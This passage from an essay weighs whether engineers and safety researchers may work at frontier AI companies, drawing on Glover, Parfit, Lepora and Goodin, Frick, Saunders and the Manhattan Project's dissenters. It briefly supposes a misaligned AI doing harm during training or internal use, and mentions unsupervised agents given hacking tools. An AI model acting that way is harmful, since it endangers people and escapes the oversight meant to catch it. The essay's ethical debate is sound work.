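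A frightened pretraining engineer is much more like George. One reader commenting on *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a plea for staff to quit, makes almost the same argument as the older chemist. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, but expects that whoever replaced the engineer would be nearly as good at capabilities research and care far less about the danger. He therefore wants worried staff to stay until enough of them can press for a pause. George could work slowly in the meantime, but an engineer who did that at a frontier company would soon lose his job, so he has to keep making the models more capable while he waits.

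### If I don't, someone else will

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Jonathan Glover, 1975) examines the older chemist's excuse and others like it. Glover noticed that most people don't take the excuse very seriously in cases like these, yet anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

One version of the excuse is that each person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover answers with a principle of divisibility, which holds each bandit responsible for his fraction of the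 total harm even if no victim could detect it. By this principle, an engineer who brings superintelligence forward by an hour can't dismiss that hour as too small to matter.

The principle doesn't apply to the engineer who says superintelligence would arrive at the same moment without him because someone else would take his place. Glover points out that refusing can have wider effects, since "acts of moral independence" weaken social pressure on everyone else. Coxon's resignation had this kind of effect when it prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak. But a complete estimate of a job's effects would already include these effects, so they can't explain why taking the job might be wrong when the estimate favours it.

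Fairness might explain why taking a job at a frontier AI company could be wrong even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) contrasts someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, with someone who doesn't bother to vote, which puts no extra burden on the other voters. Glover thought the difference mattered, but a person who cares about fairness can say that both have failed to do their part. If some engineers give up large salaries to avoid speeding up the race, one who takes a job they turned down leaves them to make the whole sacrifice.

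In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On his account, the people who do the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

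The engineers who train frontier models look like such a group. If they had all refused, the companies could not have built these models when they did. The test is harder to apply if other people are ready to step in, because even a joint refusal might not prevent the harm. But few people can do this work well, so a joint refusal would at least cause a long delay. Safety researchers mostly fall outside the group. If they had all refused, the models would still exist and might be more dangerous. They would belong to the group at a company that could not have hired its engineers or reassured its investors without them.

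Replaceability is therefore a poor defence of work that would otherwise be wrong. At best it shows that the engineer makes things no worse, and the same is true of each of Parfit's gunmen. An engineer who wants to justify pretraining work has to show that his presence makes the outcome better.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, was giving a medical talk in a poor, war-torn country when a young soldier asked whether he should use a condom when committing rape. She said yes, then wondered whether she had become complicit. That question prompted her to write *On Complicity and Compromise* with the philosopher Robert Goodin, according to Hugo Slim's review of the book (2013).

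Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. A complicit person makes an actual or potential contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Lepora and Goodin call them co-principals and hold each fully responsible. Lepora and Goodin argue that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims.

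They separate being complicit from being to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but nobody should blame him. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* expresses their view as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The teller has no choice, so his responsibility is zero, and so is his blame. A contributor who hates the wrong she is helping with still bears some blame under the first half of the formula.

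Nobody at a frontier company is trying to cause extinction, so the wrong would be exposing everyone to an unacceptable risk of it. Staff can't easily deny responsibility for their part, because they chose their jobs, most of them could find others, and people like Hubinger have said publicly how dangerous they think the technology is. The pretraining engineer and the alignment researcher differ mainly in what they contribute. To measure how central a contribution is, Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong could happen, weight each by its probability, and calculate the share in which the contribution is necessary. If there are ten equally likely routes to a dangerous model and an engineer's improvement is necessary for three of them, its centrality is 30%.

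The table applies this and their other main tests to the two jobs.

| Test | Pretraining engineer | Alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How central is the contribution? | Very, if few people could have made the same advance | Usually not very, unless a release depends on her work |
| How many decisions separate it from the harm? | Few, since he helps make the dangerous model | More, since others decide what to train and release |
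| Can anyone undo it? | Seldom, once rivals have learned of an advance | Often, since the company can drop a method |
| Does the person help make the plan? | Sometimes, if he is senior | Seldom |
| Does the person share the purpose? | He wants a more capable model | She wants a safer one |

The engineer may be a co-principal, one of the people who carry out an act, rather than a helper. Lepora and Goodin discuss the bombing of Dresden, in which hundreds of aircraft together started a firestorm. The attack consisted of what the pilots did, so each pilot was more than a helper even though his own bombs were a small part of it. If training a dangerous model itself exposes people to the risk, the engineers who train it are in a similar position.

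A person's share of responsibility also depends on their role in planning. Of two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one might help design the whole project while the other does a technical job to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Lepora and Goodin consider both complicit in making a weapon of mass destruction. A junior engineer who follows instructions can therefore claim less responsibility than the executive who set the training budget, but he is still complicit.

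The alignment researcher's title doesn't excuse her either. If managers decide, because of her method, to release a model they would otherwise have held back, her contribution to that release is essential. She has a better defence than the engineer only if she knows how the company uses her work.

Complicity can also be the right choice. Slim's example is Oskar Schindler, who mixed with Nazis and contributed to the German war effort while protecting Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin want people in such cases to admit that they are choosing a lesser evil, rather than claim innocence because their intentions are pure. They set the threshold for complicity low so that people will start justifying themselves before they have gone too far to turn back. Their formula has no units, so it can't be used to work out when a safety researcher's good work outweighs her part in the company's wrongs.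 It does show that she owes other people an explanation, and Carlsmith, for one, has tried to give his.

### Risk without consent

Carlsmith objects to private companies gambling with everyone's lives. A stricter version of his objection, that nobody may impose any risk of death on people who have not agreed to it, would rule out far too much. For example, a pilot who flies over a house slightly endangers the people asleep inside without their consent. Barbara Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that some principles philosophers devised for strange cases would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

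Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two solutions to the problem of paralysis. The first is that a risk violates someone's rights only above some threshold. The second is that even small risks infringe rights, but good enough reasons can justify the infringement.

Under a rule that permits imposing risks on others only below some threshold, flying planes can be acceptable, but gambling on superintelligence is not if the risk is anywhere near 10%. The two also differ in other ways. People who live under a flight path can usually fly too, and elected governments regulate the airlines. Insurers can compensate the survivors of a crash, but compensation would be impossible after extinction.

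The second way out depends on what counts as a good enough reason. Contractualists hold that an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects, and they don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. Johann Frick applied this idea to risk in 2015. Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains Frick's argument with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

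Frick looks at each child's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. If perfect health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, so he would choose it. Afterwards he could tell even the parents of a child who died that he had done what was best for that child, given what he knew. Other contractualists look at the outcome and would choose the first vaccine, because somebody is virtually certain to die from the second and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

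Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes. The villain will either kill the one person whose box is made of ordinary glass, or injure the other 25 and lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that this person is Zeta, Frick would save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures the other 25, so Frick would have to let the one person die. Rüger can't see why hiding her identity should change the answer.

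Their dispute matters for limited AI disasters, such as an engineered pathogen that kills thousands of people nobody can name in advance, but much less for extinction. The vaccine poses a tiny risk to each child, although somebody will almost certainly die. In an extinction everyone dies together, so each person's risk is the same as the risk that anyone dies.

Frick's approach can favour launching superintelligence sooner. Suppose launching it now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and waiting five years would halve that risk. A healthy child can complain that an early launch lowers her chance of survival by ten percentage points. A patient with a year to live can complain that waiting deprives her of an 80% chance of a cure, if superintelligence would cure her. The patient's complaint is stronger, so someone who follows Frick might have to favour the early launch. Anyone who finds that absurd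 has a reason to doubt his approach, or to think that a decision of this size needs people's permission as well as a good argument.

A safety researcher can avoid much of this difficulty. If others would build superintelligence anyway, she is choosing between, say, a 20% risk that everyone dies and a 19.999% risk. Any risk she adds falls on the same people whose danger she reduces, and she can tell each of them that she acted in their interest. This may also explain why it seems permissible for Jim to shoot. If he picks a captive at random, each captive's chance of survival rises from zero to 95%.

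But the captives beg Jim to accept, whereas the public has not asked anyone to build superintelligence. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save his life, but not on a conscious patient who refuses, however good the odds. The public is also able to refuse, since people can vote and legislatures can pass laws. It is hard to say what would count as permission. Carlsmith held off signing a public call for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until the technology had scientific and public support, partly because he had not worked out how much public support a technology should need. Unanimity is impossible, but a company could at least accept a government's power to stop it, as Amodei says he does.

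A safety researcher's work is easier to justify than her employer's because she reduces a danger that other people create. A capabilities researcher can't make this argument so easily, because he adds to the danger himself and hopes that something else, such as his company's example to its rivals, will more than make up for it.

### How much evidence such a risk requires

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. Looking back on the atomic bomb, he came to distrust simply choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences, because a clever person can be biased or misled. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposes rules that should limit the damage when someone is wrong.

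Saunders began thinking about them when OpenAI was drafting a framework for rating how dangerous its models were. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a model with the worst rating, "critical". When staff discussed this, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release such a model until it had reduced the danger, and OpenAI made the promise. He was still unhappy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers.

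The most relevant rule is that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders would not accept benefits only 1.1 times the harms. Ten times might be enough, if whoever imposes the risk is confident that the estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten and independent reviewers have checked them. He ranks evidence of safety from mathematical proof, the strongest, down to "vibes". A patch for one dangerous behaviour that a model has shown ranks near the bottom, because developers who don't understand the cause can't know how many similar faults remain.

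By this standard, no company should be building superintelligence now. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it, which leaves the company very far from having overwhelming evidence.

It is less clear that the rule should govern an individual's choice of job. In the favourable version of the earlier example, the safety researcher removes 0.0004 percentage points of risk and adds about 0.00014. Her benefit is less than three times the harm, so she fails Saunders' test even though the world is safer with her in the job. Saunders could accept that result, since he fears mistaken action more than mistaken inaction when failure is permanent. But if others are building superintelligence anyway, failing to make it safer could be just as permanent. His rule makes most sense for people who decide whether to train or release a model. For someone choosing a job, a narrow margin means that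 a small error could reverse the answer. A security engineer who adds almost no risk would pass the test easily.

### A rule for every developer

Everyone would be safer if no developer built superintelligence before learning how to control it. One argument is that each developer should therefore hold off until then, whatever its rivals do. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Some decision theorists similarly argue that if several people reason alike, each should choose as if choosing for all of them, because the others will probably reach the same answer.

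Carlsmith did not think this argument required Anthropic to shut down. Statements by some current and potential developers suggest they would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their decisions don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't in any useful sense choose for them.

This defeats the simplest form of the argument, but a better rule is available. A developer could promise to stop as soon as its serious rivals verifiably agree to stop, and to work for that agreement in the meantime. If everyone followed this rule, the race would end. A company would have to do much more to follow it than to blame its rivals. Saunders thinks anyone who races should first make a serious attempt at the alternatives, including diplomacy, and should find out how close the rival really is. In his view, the rival may be less of a threat than it appears, because a competitor that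 has kept up partly by copying the leader might not be able to overtake it.

Carlsmith's reply is also weaker for employees than for companies. An Anthropic engineer's reasoning won't influence a reckless developer, but colleagues who share her fears may well reason the same way. If the pretraining staff who signed the July letter all stay because each expects the others to stay, they are making a joint choice without noticing it, and together they would be very hard to replace.

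The same test favours safety research. A person who fears AI could reasonably want every frontier company to have good safety researchers, but would find it much harder to want every engineer who shares that fear to keep making models more capable.

### What the Manhattan Project's dissenters achieved

Many scientists joined the American project to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 for that reason. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its own attempt, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds before the bombing of Hiroshima.

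His departure did not delay the bomb, and he had little chance to persuade his colleagues because he had agreed not to tell them why he was leaving. He achieved more afterwards. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

The physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory stayed and objected. In a June 1945 report, they urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island, before international observers, and predicted that a surprise attack would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent. A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

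Leo Szilárd, one of the seven, then organised a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to accept terms of surrender before using the bomb. Saunders recounts that the petition never reached Truman, and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. After the war, atomic scientists, including some of the seven, campaigned successfully for civilian instead of military control of atomic energy in the United States.

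Neither leaving nor objecting changed how the government used the bomb. Rotblat did stop working on it once his reason for doing so was gone, which would matter to Williams even though it saved nobody. The Franck committee objected about five weeks before the first test, when the government no longer needed much from them. Scientists who want to influence a dangerous project probably have to act while it still depends on their work.

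Rotblat had also joined for a reason that could stop applying, and he noticed when it did. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but kept working after it no longer applied. Saunders concludes that anyone in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop. He adds that a company could stop racing without closing, by making its existing models more reliable instead of more intelligent.

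The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in several ways. Germany dropped out of the race to build a bomb, while AI companies can see their rivals releasing new models every few months. The physicists were making a weapon in strict secrecy for a government at war, whereas AI staff are making a product they hope will cure diseases, and they can resign and say why. These differences make it easier to justify joining an AI company but harder to justify keeping quiet there.

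The Franck committee could also assume that a finished bomb would do nothing until somebody decided to use it. A misaligned AI might do harm during training or internal use, before anyone had made such a decision. The closest parallel from the 1940s is the fear that the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere and end all life. Physicists calculated that this would not happen, and one commenter on Saunders' essay notes that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking until the day of the test. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Saunders could accept a nuclear test on evidence as strong as the physicists had, though he thinks a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high.

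### Whether staff deserve public blame

The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Cal Newport told readers in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that they should be angry. In his view, Anthropic's staff had admitted to building what they believed was a weapon of mass destruction, which they might set off by accident, and had no interest in stopping. Newport doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but his criticism doesn't depend on whether they can, because firing what you believe is a loaded gun into a crowd is terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty.

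Newport also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop giving powerful hacking tools to agents that run unsupervised for days, with almost no effect on their expected revenue. If he is right, staff who work on such agents can't defend the work as commercially necessary.

Some critics want to shame AI companies' employees as well as the companies themselves. They say well-meaning people have spent years trying to nudge the companies from inside while the danger grew, and that moral stigma has been one of the most effective ways to fight harmful industries such as tobacco. They also think it is hard to believe people who accuse AI companies of endangering every child but stay friendly with the staff. High pay strengthens the critics' case, because it gives staff a motive to ignore their doubts and means most could afford to leave.

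Other people think this would backfire. An alignment researcher at OpenAI found it abhorrent when one online argument turned to comparisons with Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. He said the comparison did not make him want to talk to the people making it, and he thought radicals often delay the causes they support. Another participant called the work evil but would not say the same of most of the people doing it, because calling them evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?* objected to its claim that staff are deceiving themselves. He pointed out that believers and atheists say the same of each other, and that it is often false.

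Newport's article shows another danger of public blame. Hubinger and Marks had issued a warning, which his title turns into a threat. Their candour drew his anger, while colleagues who privately hold the same views and say nothing escaped it. If insiders are condemned more for being honest about the risk than for staying silent, fewer will speak, and the public will know less about what the companies are building.

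Staff should not be exempt from criticism for that reason, but critics should focus on decisions. Whoever chose to release Astra despite its testers' doubts is more responsible than the testers, and the engineers who trained it are more responsible than someone who designed its billing page. It is also fair to ask any employee who thinks her company's product might kill everyone why she works there. She may have a good answer, and people whose lives are at stake are entitled to hear it.
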